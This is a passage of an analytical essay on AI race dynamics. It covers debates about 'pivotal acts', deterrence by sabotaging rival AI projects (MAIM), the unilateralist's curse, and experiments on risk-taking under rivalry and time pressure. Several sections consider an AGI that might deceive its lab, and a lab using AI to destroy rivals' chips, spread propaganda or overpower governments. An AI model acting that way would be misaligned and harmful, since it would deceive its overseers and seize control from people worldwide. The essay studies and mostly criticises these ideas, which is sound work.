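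The two consequences of intention he described are part of the case against Idea B. He also thought the act itself would be dangerous, because a lab would be asking a new AGI to carry out, or at least design, an invasion of other people's property all over the world, and that AGI might be deceiving the lab or misaligned in a way nobody understood.

The distinction works only if rivals can tell who controls the weapon and when its owner would use it. A competitor may tolerate an emergency system under public control, but will not be reassured if the system's operators take orders from the leading lab. Yudkowsky commented on the post that even Idea A sounded obviously impossible in real life, and that he would change how he talked about pivotal acts if Critch made it happen.

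### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling described the general mechanism, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Two sides that would both prefer peace may still fight, because each fears that the other is about to strike and knows that the other has the same fear.

An invented example shows how each lab's fear of attack can increase the other's. Two labs can each leave the other alone or try to disable it. Peace is worth 10 to each lab, and being disabled is worth 0. Disabling the rival is worth *s*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. Each lab knows its own *s* but not the other's. If both strike, each has an even chance of disabling the other first.

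A lab with no fear of its rival would strike only if *s* were above 10, and the chance of that is about 17%. But each lab knows this about the other. If *p* is the chance that the rival strikes, holding back is worth 10(1 − *p*) and striking is worth *s*(1 − *p*/2). A lab should therefore strike when

*s* > 10(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*/2)

With *p* at 17%, the threshold falls from 10 to about 9.1, so the chance that a lab attacks rises to 24%. The rival can work this out too, which raises the chance to 28%, then 30%, and eventually to 33%, where it settles. Half the labs that attack at that point would have chosen peace if they had been sure of getting it. If *s* could be as high as 20, half of all labs would attack without provocation, and fear would eventually drive the rest to attack too.

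A first strike is less likely when it is less decisive. If backups and spare hardware let a disabled lab recover half of what peace would have been worth to it, the chance of an attack settles at about 22% instead of 33%.

Real labs and states would find it harder to estimate *p*. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two sides may disagree about who is ahead. One side could also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had broken into its systems. They add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

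The example leaves out most of what a frightened lab would do. It would probably speed up its work, improve its security or go to its government before it considered attacking anyone. Speeding up makes rivals more nervous, while better security should calm things down as long as rivals don't see it as preparation for a fight.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some writers hope to use this vulnerability to encourage restraint. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence between major powers called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower would start a nuclear war because both would be destroyed.

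Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to build superintelligence should expect other states to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. They would act because the project might get out of control or, if it stayed under control, might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A state that expects this sabotage has little reason to start the project.

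Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are calling for attacks on other countries. They say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, in which states already have the means and motive to threaten such attacks, and suggesting how to keep it stable. They contrast MAIM with proposals to seize a monopoly through superintelligence, and with pivotal acts in which one group, perhaps not even a state, destroys the world's AI chips. MAIM is closer to Critch's Idea A, because governments rather than labs hold the means of sabotage. But it relies on hostile governments threatening one another, whereas Critch wanted a capability that humanity would keep for emergencies.

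Whether the threat restrains the leader depends mainly on how likely the leader is to be caught. Suppose a project needs 12 months, and each month there is a 10% chance that a foreign state finds it and wrecks it. The project has a 28% chance of finishing. If the lab skips enough tests to finish in six months, that chance rises to 53%. If it instead takes the full 12 months but hides well enough to halve the monthly risk, the chance is 54%. Doing both raises it to 74%. A threat this weak rewards the behaviour that Critch feared. A lab that hides its project also can't easily invite outsiders to check its work.

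By contrast, if the monthly chance of sabotage is 50%, the project has less than a 2% chance of lasting six months. Hiding the project and speeding it up together raise this to only about 18%, and most teams would do better not to start. So this kind of deterrence needs very good monitoring, and partly effective deterrence could be worse than none.

Deterrence also requires the projects to stay vulnerable to attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question how vulnerable a large, well-funded and perhaps state-backed project would be to cyberattack. They think that better surveillance, itself a product of AI, might make secret sabotage increasingly difficult. If projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. A lab that improved its security just to stop thieves would therefore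 also take away its rivals' options short of missile strikes.

Nuclear deterrence works best when neither side can destroy the other's weapons in a first strike. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state must keep its ability to sabotage its rivals' AI projects while its own project remains exposed to sabotage. A team whose AI could disable its rivals' hackers and missiles would no longer be deterred, so the period just before it gained that ability would be very tense.

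Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless see an advantage in mutual deterrence over racing. Deterrence slows both states, whereas a state in a race tries to slow its rival and speed itself up. This would be a relief to a lab worried about losing its window of opportunity, provided it believed that the threat also held back its rivals.

### Would states really attack?

A preventive attack is one made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. States have gone to war for this reason before, but Rendall and colleagues, two of whom wrote *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that they would do so over AI at present. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. That complacency makes them less likely to start a war over AI, though it also leaves them unprepared for a misaligned one.

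It is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues cite conflicting views, including a commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND on *Superintelligence Strategy*. Missiles could destroy data centres, but the two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless, and they cite another RAND paper on the risks of preventive attack.

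They allow for exceptions. The United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI systems were plainly improving themselves in an "intelligence explosion". An AI race could also make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China disputes its status.

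If these doubts are right, they weaken MAIM, because few states fear a threat they don't expect anyone to carry out. They also weaken the leader's excuse for hurrying, since foreign governments would be unlikely to attack it soon. Both conclusions could reverse once a lab's AI begins to improve quickly and other states can see that it is improving. The lab would also be most tempted to act then, so earlier years without an attack should offer little comfort.

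A popular argument for racing has the same problem. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a large lead and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume that China would not launch a preventive war to stop this, and would then accept American terms or be overthrown with tolerable losses. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead always increases safety, but its teams cannot attack each other.

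### The case for acting alone

None of this proves that a unilateral act is a bad idea. The AI researcher John Wentworth, who made the argument about gain-of-function research, told Critch that listing a plan's harms is not enough to reject it, because the alternative may be worse. He thought Critch had to show one of two things and had shown neither. The first is that a unilateral act would be so bad that avoiding it is worth a much higher chance of human extinction. The second is that aiming for a unilateral act would not reduce that chance much more than aiming for a joint one.

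Wentworth estimated that a unilateral act was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed than a joint one, "even accounting for the part where other players react to the intention". A team acting alone has to solve a very hard technical problem, but a joint act needs all the major governments to agree on a measure that works and carry it out together. If, for example, rivals' reactions cut the team's chance of success from 10% to 5%, and the governments have a 0.1% chance, the team is still fifty times as likely to succeed.

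Another participant, Rob Bensinger, extended the argument in the discussion of Critch's follow-up post. He expects careful projects to be much slower than careless ones, and expects an AGI to destroy the world within a few years of the first AGI unless somebody intervenes. Adding steps to the most careful project could then be suicidal, because the project might run out of time or cut corners to make up for the delay. He distinguished between an option that is less likely to cause harm and one that is less likely to be followed by harm. For example, when American regulators held up COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm from bad tests, but far more harm followed from the lack of testing.

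He also thought that a taboo on discussing pivotal acts would make a rash one more likely, because a team that had never been able to mention the idea would have to make up a plan at the last minute, whereas one that had considered it for decades might handle the decision well. This is a good point against Critch, whose advice could leave a lab with the same temptation and less preparation. But open discussion would also alarm the rivals, unless it took place in universities and governments rather than inside the labs.

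For his moral argument, Wentworth adapted an analogy from another commenter, who had compared a pivotal act to releasing a harmless virus that makes people more willing to ban dangerous virus research. Wentworth instead imagined a virus that makes everyone immune to all other viruses. He said one should obviously release it if it worked as advertised, because official approval would take at least a decade and people would die in the meantime. He suspected that many people reject pivotal acts because such acts sound like something a villain would do.

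The analogy shows that people can die while a team waits for permission. But it depends on the virus working, and a team that had to act in secret and in a hurry would have little reason to be sure it does.

The comparison of success rates also leaves out the effects of failure. Suppose a unilateral attempt has a 10% chance of success and a joint attempt 0.1%, and that success guarantees survival. A failed joint attempt leaves humanity's remaining chance of survival unchanged, but a failed unilateral one halves it by frightening everybody into racing.

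| Chance of survival with no attempt | After a joint attempt | After a unilateral attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% | 10.9% |
| 30% | 30.1% | 23.5% |

The unilateral attempt is a hundred times as likely to succeed in both rows, but it is the worse choice in the second. Wentworth's conclusion follows if humanity is almost certainly doomed otherwise. People who think the world has a fair chance without the attempt have more to lose if it fails. A participant who disagreed with Bensinger called this difference one of the main reasons the two sides could not agree.

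### What governments did about dangerous viruses

The failure to ban gain-of-function research is the main evidence that governments won't help. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that anyone who expects governments to respond well to AGI should be able to explain why governments funded this research. He could think of two explanations. Perhaps hardly anybody in or near government was trying to stop it, or perhaps such decisions are largely a matter of luck, in which case people should look at many other technologies to see how often governments act sensibly.

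The record on viruses is a little more mixed than the argument implies. The United States halted funding for some gain-of-function research in 2014, then lifted the moratorium in 2017. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes President Trump as preparing to crack down on virology research after COVID-19 made public a debate that scientists had kept among themselves. A ban was always possible, but it took a disaster to revive the idea. This precedent offers no help if the first AI disaster kills everyone.

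Other participants thought the analogy was weak because governments respond to threats to themselves. A pandemic kills people but may leave the state stronger, whereas an AI that could overthrow a government would get its attention. Someone replied that COVID-19 had badly strained both the American and Chinese governments. One participant pointed out that the United States had taken the drastic and costly step of denying AI chips to China but had done nothing comparable for virus research.

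That does show that governments can act forcefully on AI, but the restrictions were aimed at a rival country and did not require American labs to be more careful. According to Rendall and colleagues, the United States has also loosened them repeatedly, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. One of the participants who expected governments to react thought that whether the reaction would be helpful, harmful or random was one of the most uncertain parts of the whole problem, and therefore worth trying to influence.

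### Critch's answer

Critch replied that Wentworth was still judging the act without considering what led up to it. A lab needs years of hiring and planning to prepare for an invasive act, and the fear and panic it causes during those years count against the lab. Wentworth answered that he had already included them. The exchange ended there because neither offered a figure for how much the reaction would reduce a lab's chances.

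In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak and obviously safe AI could stop all other AIs from destroying the world, and took this as a reason not to entrust the task to any single lab. He thought the world could change course through many smaller steps by different institutions. His example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one lab imposed it, but what Critch called a pivotal process if several states and companies designed and built the emitters and installed them in their own territories.

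He argued that the process would be safer because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, because the participants would not keep alarming others with plans to transform the world by themselves and would not have to hire people who think like villains. He did not predict that humanity would manage it.

Yudkowsky harshly criticized Critch's proposal, asking what sort of world dictatorship would run the emitters and watch every computer, and what it would do to countries that refused. He said he had talked about burning all the world's AI chips to be frank that such measures are frightening, and that nobody could tell whether Critch's proposal was less frightening until it was less vague. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system were in the United States and the suspected rogue AI were in China. A false alarm could then amount to an attack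 on a nuclear power.

These objections show that spreading an action across many institutions does not make it gentle, but they do not refute Critch's point about rivals. A country that helped design a system and controls the part in its own territory has less reason to fear a surprise attack than one that learns of the system from a defector. The proposal is weakest when a major country refuses to join, because the other countries must then leave a gap in the system or use force.

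### Facing every government at once

The plan to act alone also has a problem, because governments would treat the lab as an enemy and rebuild the chip factories. The commenter who pointed this out concluded that the lab would need to be able to hold off every army on Earth. To make the shutdown last, it would also have to become a sort of world government or take control of the existing ones. The plan appealed to people because it was supposed to need only a limited AI, which would be easier to align, but defeating every army and then running the world safely would take a much more capable one.

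Wentworth agreed that destroying the chips would not be enough, since something would have to stop people from making more. But he denied that the lab would need an army. He suggested that an AI might use propaganda to avoid angering governments, or build tiny machines that destroy chips and are very hard to get rid of. He offered these only to show how many options there might be. The commenter replied that propaganda on that scale was another way of taking over, and that people would find ways round the machines.

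Another commenter, who had built hardware and software systems, doubted that such an attack could be both complete and secret. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, targeted one known system and probably took the resources of two states. By his estimate, it destroyed perhaps 10% of the centrifuges. A lab would have to reach every competitor, including those with offline backups and spare chips in storage. New kinds of machine would need new factories, and even ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s. In that time, technicians would talk, competitors would try to hire them, and the government might take over the lab.

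A much more capable AI might overcome some of these obstacles, and AI systems in 2026 find software flaws far better than any available to the commenters in 2022. Even so, a plan that needs factories gives rivals months to notice it, whereas a software attack might take effect before anyone could respond.

One participant thought the lab's original intentions would hardly matter. On this view, by the time the lab could carry out a pivotal act, it would have an aligned AGI that would persuade it to make the right decision about whether to do so. Rivals would foresee this and ignore the lab's earlier attitude. This argument puts a lot of trust in the AI when trust is most dangerous. A misaligned AGI might also recommend that the team act immediately, and rivals could not tell whether the team's advice came from an aligned AGI or a misaligned one.

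### Which disagreements are factual?

Most of the dispute is about facts, even when it sounds like an argument over who is a villain, and researchers could study some of those facts now. Records of staff moving between labs would help show how quickly plans leak. Security exercises could test how much of a well-defended project an attacker can disable and how soon the project recovers. Historians could count, as Byrnes suggests, how often governments have restrained a profitable technology before a disaster.

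Other facts cannot be known yet, including how capable an AI would have to be to shut down every rival for good, and how likely humanity is to survive if nobody tries. Participants mostly relied on intuition for these. Bensinger gave about a 2–5% chance that, if anything saves the future, it will be a pivotal process. An opponent gave a planned pivotal act the same 2–5%. Each thought the approach the other favoured was very unlikely to work, and another commenter had already noted that people readily find others' ideas more impossible than their own.

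People who agreed on the size of the risks would still disagree about values. Some would refuse to force a shutdown on the world without its consent, even if refusing meant a somewhat higher risk of extinction, and others would consider that refusal monstrous. Wentworth acknowledged that some of his opponents might hold the first view but guessed that few did. He expected most of them to argue that acting alone would not reduce the risk much more than other approaches would, which is a claim about how rivals and governments behave.

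## Do people in this position misjudge the risk?

Even if several teams each estimate the danger as well as the evidence allows, the one that acts will tend to be one that estimated it too low.

### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose five labs could each carry out the same act, and the act would in fact do more harm than good. Each lab studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the act is a good idea. Nothing happens only if all five get it right, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one lab acts is therefore 41%. With ten labs it is 65%, and with twenty it is 88%. (For *N* labs that each have a chance *p* of making the mistake, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.)

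Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In their model, every actor wants what is best for the world and is as likely to underrate an act as to overrate it. An actor who underrates it does nothing, but this does not stop the others, so the outcome depends on the most favourable opinion even if the group's average opinion is very accurate. One of their examples is the release of wild rabbits in Australia. Many people could have released them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, believing that a few rabbits would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

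Real labs' mistakes would not be independent, because the labs hire from one another, read the same papers and run similar tests. If labs always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful act would stay at 10% however many labs there were. Shared mistakes therefore weaken the curse, but they also make other labs less likely to object when one lab is about to make a mistake.

A lab with no competitors could have a similar problem. If it reconsiders an irreversible act every month, with a 10% chance each time of wrongly approving it, the chance that it has gone ahead by the fifth month is again 41%. Its mistakes in different months would not be fully independent either, but the lab can revisit any decision to wait, so a single wrong approval is enough to cause the irreversible act.

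The unilateralist's curse can also undermine restraint. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a single actor may be able to block something that needs everyone's agreement. If five labs are considering a worthwhile joint pause, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause fails 41% of the time. Critch's pivotal process has the same weakness if it needs every major lab or country to take part.

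### Correcting for the curse

The simplest remedy is to share evidence and vote. If the five labs agree to follow the majority, the harmful act goes ahead only if at least three make the mistake, and the chance of that is under 1%. A team that must surprise its rivals can't hold such a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that such a team should imagine the vote and act only if it expects a majority in favour.

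A lab can also adjust its own estimate of what an act is worth. Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may well have paid too much, because all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. Sensible bidders allow for this by offering less than their own estimate. A lab can make a similar adjustment by asking what the act is likely to be worth if no other lab favours it.

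For example, suppose that acts of this kind are worth zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that each lab's estimate has a random error of the same size. A lab whose estimate is +1 should expect the true value to be about +0.5, because part of its estimate is probably error. If it then learns that four equally well-informed labs all put the value below zero, it should lower its expectation to about −0.5. Under the same assumptions, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each lab should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two labs, or above 1 when there are four.

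*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the LessWrong forum, argues that an agent can avoid much of the unilateralist's curse by allowing for its own fallibility. But a lab can make this adjustment only if it believes that others could have acted and chose not to. A lab with a large lead will probably think that nobody else has been able to act yet, so it can learn nothing from their inaction.

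*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online essay, raises a historical objection in defence of unilateral action, quoting Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history may not support their principle. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so conformist that the curse was a useful counterweight. The historical record is also a poor guide to acts that risk extinction, because nobody would be left to record an extinction.

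### Why the first lab may be an optimistic one

Optimism may also help a lab to gain its lead. Bostrom and colleagues make a similar point about who should vote on a risky initiative. Some actors cannot undertake it only because they thought it a bad idea years ago and stopped developing the ability. A vote among those who can act would exclude them and favour the enthusiasts. Similarly, a lab that took the danger of AGI very seriously might have slowed down or never started, so it would not be the one making the decision.

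Suppose five labs are building systems that each carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. The labs' estimates of this risk are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and labs with lower estimates work faster. The first lab to finish will be the one with the lowest estimate, which will average about 14%. With ten labs, it will average about 12%.

Speed also depends on money, talent and luck. If the correlation between optimism and speed is only 0.5, the fastest of the five labs will estimate the risk at about 17% on average. If there is no correlation, selection causes no error.

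Underestimating the risk by six points is enough to change the decision. In the waiting calculation, a month of testing cut the risk from 20% to 15%. A team was better off waiting if it faced a 30% chance of being stopped and thought humanity would have a 70% chance of survival if that happened. Suppose the team instead estimates the two risks at 14% and 10.5%. It will act, because it expects an 81.7% chance of survival if it acts and 80.5% if it waits. The true chances are 76.0% if it acts and 77.5% if it waits.

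Nobody has measured how strongly optimism correlates with speed among AI labs, and selection could favour other beliefs. Some people may found a lab because they think AGI is very dangerous and trust nobody else to build it. They could judge their own system fairly and still be too pessimistic about everyone else's, which would increase what Tan calls the saviour premium. Too much optimism about one's own system and too much pessimism about others' both make acting early look better than it is.

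Selection may continue inside the lab. Employees who think its plans are reckless can leave, and ambitious people who like risk may be more likely to reach the top. Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen (2025), in *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences*, found that people with a strong motive to dominate others were more willing to take risks and more likely to see risks as beneficial. Such people may also be more likely to end up running AI labs, though this is only a plausible guess. If they are, a lab's leaders could see less danger than its staff do, even if nobody has changed their mind.

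### An experimental AI race

Being in the lead might also change people's behaviour, though selection would operate even if it didn't. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using pairs of people recruited online. Each person played a company in a technological race. In every round, both players chose between a Safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an Unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

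A winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had made half their moves Unsafe therefore faced a 30% risk. Players who tied faced the same kind of risk, and losers faced none.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, the shares of Unsafe moves were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. The 10% group, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a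 modest difference that was barely statistically significant.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent's last move had been Unsafe, after controlling for the player's own last move and position. In the preregistered statistical model, however, this association was weaker and narrowly missed significance.

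The effect of being ahead depended on what players had done in the previous round. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a one-step lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe move by about a quarter in the fullest analysis. The reduction was smaller and not statistically significant when the analysis didn't account for the player's first move. For players who had just made an Unsafe move, being ahead was associated with slightly higher odds of making another. A simpler analysis that ignored these differences showed no sign that leaders played more safely overall.

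The rules also make it hard to separate a player's position from the player's habits. The only way to get ahead is to make more Unsafe moves than the opponent, and a player who leads by one step has made exactly two more. Every outright winner therefore took more risks than the loser. This is the selection effect again, but here it comes from the rules rather than the players' beliefs.

Critch predicted that a team already ahead would behave rashly, and the experiment counts partly against this. A leader in a pair that had just played Safe was more cautious, and the player who was behind had more reason to gamble. But leaders in this game could be overtaken, not shut down, and they never held a finished technology that they would lose if they didn't use it.

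The high rate of Unsafe play is also poor evidence that people misjudge risk, because Unsafe was often the sensible choice. With a maximum risk of 60%, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect about 27 points each. If one of them always chose Safe, that player could expect only about 5. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, a player who is behind can choose Unsafe at no risk as long as they stay behind. This is because only players who win or tie suffer setbacks in the game, but an AGI catastrophe would also harm the lab that came second. Each player also risked only their own earnings, so the game could not show whether people take more care when a mistake would hurt everybody.

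### Power that might not last

A team with a powerful technology and little time to use it has power that it expects to lose. *Something to lose and nothing to gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) tested how unstable power affects risk-taking, using four studies that compared people with and without power in stable and unstable hierarchies. The tasks included a decision about an organisation, a blackjack game, and a game in which players pumped up a balloon. Powerful people took more risks when their position was unstable than when it was stable, while powerless people showed the reverse pattern.

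Stress seemed to explain the result. In *Power and Risk* (2012), Jordan reported that people in the two risk-taking groups had faster heart rates, and that directly putting people under stress also made them take more risks. She compared them with other primates, whose low-ranking animals take more risks than dominant ones when the hierarchy is stable, for example by starting fights, while dominant animals take more risks when it is unstable. The laboratory effects appeared within fifteen minutes, and she thought they might be stronger in real positions of power, where people are constantly reminded of how secure their position is.

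Two other experiments found almost the opposite among people who strongly want power. In the first, being put in charge made these people more cautious but made people with little interest in power take more risks. In the second, people who wanted power were more cautious only when the hierarchy was unstable and they could lose their position. When they could not lose their position, both kinds of people took more risks.

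The people who run frontier labs probably wanted to be in charge, so the second pair of experiments may apply better to them. But what those experiments imply about lab leaders depends on how the leaders think they could lose their position. A player in an experiment may keep power by avoiding a bad gamble, while a lab leader who expects to lose the lead by delaying may think that acting quickly is the cautious choice.

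The explanation based on stress is also uncertain. In *Stress and risk preferences versus noise*, researchers put some of 194 people through a standard stressful task and then asked them to make risky choices. Stress had no significant effect on their appetite for risk once the analysis allowed for errors. Other research suggests that the body's stress response reduces risk-taking during long periods of uncertainty, such as a financial crisis. A lab worried about its lead for months would be closer to that situation than to a short experiment.

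Cause and effect could also run the other way. *Rank, Stress, and Risk* (2024) conjectures that people who lose rank take risks to regain it, and that this risk-taking connects rank with stress. Many experiments on power compare powerful people with powerless ones and include no neutral group, according to *Low power individuals in social power research*, a review by Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues. A difference attributed to having power may therefore come from lacking it.

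### Rivals and rank

A rival may affect people more than an ordinary competitor does. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found that rivalry increased risk-taking and physical arousal, and made people focus more on what they could gain. Labs founded partly out of distrust of one another seem more like rivals than like strangers in an experiment.

Being watched by equals can have a similar effect, at least on men. Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby reported in *Relative status regulates risky decision making about resources in men* (2008) that men who had suffered a financial loss were more willing to gamble to recover it if they believed men of equal status were watching and judging them. They could instead take a smaller, certain gain with the same average value. A lab's leaders often know their counterparts personally, so some may feel a similar pressure after falling behind.

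Contests give better evidence about position. In experiments that Fernández Domingos and Han cite, people often took more risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took most of the prize. Genakos and Pagliero (2012) studied a more realistic case, professional weightlifting, where competitors must announce the weight they will try to lift, so the risk they intend to take can be observed whether or not the lift succeeds. Lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while those in front or far behind took less. Lifters near the top also performed worse than expected, although they had the most to gain from doing well.

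The evidence from lifters suggests watching the second-placed AI lab at least as closely as the first. It doesn't show that the leading lab is safe. A lifter in first place can stay there with a modest lift, but a lab that expects to be shut down has no comparable low-risk option unless it can persuade somebody to leave it alone.

### Deciding in a hurry

Experiments mostly don't show that time pressure makes people reckless. In *Tempus Fugit*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2011) asked 176 students to choose between gambles with real money at stake. One group had 4 seconds for most choices and the other had 60, although the unhurried students typically took only about 6. Time pressure made no difference when the students could only gain money, and most of them avoided risk either way. When they could only lose money, the unhurried students mildly favoured gambling and the hurried ones preferred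 the safer choice.

When options mixed gains and losses, hurried students were more likely to avoid an option with a noticeable loss and more likely to choose one with a noticeable gain. In the published version, Kocher and colleagues reported the same pattern from two experiments and suggested that people in a hurry concentrate on their overall chance of breaking even. That could matter to a team that believes the world is heading for certain disaster. A desperate act may seem to offer the only chance of a good outcome, and the team may look less closely at how likely the act is to work.

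Other experiments have found different results for losses. In a series with more than 1,700 people in three countries, those who had to answer within seven seconds took more risks with losses, and fewer with gains, than those who had to wait before answering. *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?* (Belli, Carrillat and colleagues, 2024) combined 213 results from 83 papers, covering 65,574 people. Time pressure increased the preference for risk in 38.5% of the results and decreased it in 61.5%.

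Much of the disagreement came from differences between the tasks. Belli and colleagues found that people had a weaker preference for risk when the time limit was ambiguous than when it was objective. A lab's time limit is usually ambiguous, because the lab has to guess when its rivals will move. On this evidence, not knowing exactly how much time is left might make a lab more careful.

Many of these experiments have a problem, however. *Risk, time pressure, and selection effects* warns that some people fail to answer in time, and that leaving them out can distort the results if they differ from those who finish. Kocher and colleagues excluded students from an analysis if they had missed the time limit on any of the choices it used.

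The effect of framing looks more reliable. People often choose differently when the same outcomes are described as gains rather than losses. *Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision Making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2017) found that time pressure strengthens this tendency, and Roberts and colleagues replicated the result in 2021. A team told it has a last chance to save humanity might therefore choose differently from one told it is about to gamble with everybody's lives, and the difference could be larger if the teams are in a hurry.

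These experiments involve decisions made in seconds, usually by people choosing alone for small amounts of money. A lab with three weeks to act could still spend days on a decision and ask specialists for advice. But time pressure can be dangerous even if it does not make anyone like risk more. In one experiment, people made more risky choices under time pressure mainly because their choices became less consistent, with no systematic change in their preferences.

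Inconsistent judgement makes the unilateralist's curse worse, because larger random errors make it more likely that at least one lab will think a harmful act worthwhile. Suppose the true value of an act is −1, and five labs each estimate it with an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. Each lab has a 16% chance of wrongly approving the act, and the chance that at least one does is 58%. If hurry increases the standard deviation to 1.5, these chances rise to 25% and 77%, even though the labs are no more optimistic on average.

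### Groups under threat

A group of senior staff would probably make the decision, and a group can ignore information that some of its members have. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton argued in 1981 that organisations under threat tend to become rigid. They consider less information, concentrate control at the top and fall back on familiar responses. This rigidity can help against a familiar threat, where the old response may be right, but it does harm when the situation is new, as a lab's first decision about AGI would be. Their paper reviewed earlier research on individuals, groups and organisations, so it is better evidence that this response is plausible than that it is common.

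In 1972, the psychologist Irving Janis described a related problem, groupthink. He used case studies such as the failed American-backed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba to argue that close-knit groups can value agreement so highly that they stop examining their plans. Because these cases were chosen for their bad outcomes, they can't show how often such groups succeed.

Later experiments supported only parts of the theory. Flowers (1977) gave some teams a leader who welcomed different views and others a leader who pushed a preferred solution. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members already knew one another. Turner and colleagues (1992), however, found that cohesion and threat together could lead to poor decisions. Groups did better when they had an excuse for possible failure, which suggests that members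 were partly trying to protect the group's image.

These groups had little at stake, but the effect of a domineering leader seems likely to carry over to a lab. People only have to notice what the leader wants and keep quiet about their doubts. An employee whose salary, shares and friendships depend on the lab has more reason to do that than a volunteer in a short experiment. The effect of cohesion is harder to predict, because colleagues who trust one another may find it easier to disagree. Critch expected a team with hostile plans to lose that trust. Staff might then see a colleague's doubts as disloyalty when the team most needed to hear them.

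## What did the early nuclear programmes do under the same pressure?

The builders of the first nuclear weapons worked under pressure for years, compared with the hour or so that experiments can impose, and they left letters, minutes and memoirs. During the Second World War, American and British scientists feared that Germany was ahead of them. From 1945 the United States knew that it was in the lead and that the Soviet Union would catch up, while the Soviet programme knew that it was behind.

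### The fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, which releases energy. By the spring of 1939 the German war office had a secret nuclear project. Two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, warned that no shelter would protect people against a German atomic bomb, and said the best answer was to threaten Germany with a similar bomb. Frisch later said he had kept pursuing the idea because some German scientists had very probably had it too.

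In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord considers this fear reasonable even with hindsight. Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, so it could have afforded a serious attempt. By April 1942, its physicists had passed an important milestone in reactor design, three months before the Americans. But they never made the case for a much larger programme, and their reactors never sustained a chain reaction. Ord adds that signs of American work slightly sped up the German programme. This is a small example of how Critch expected rivals to react.

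The Americans spent heavily to save time. They developed several methods of enriching uranium at once, and two kinds of bomb, because they could not tell which would be ready in time. A hurried team with enough money can keep fallbacks, so haste does not always mean fewer precautions.

### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

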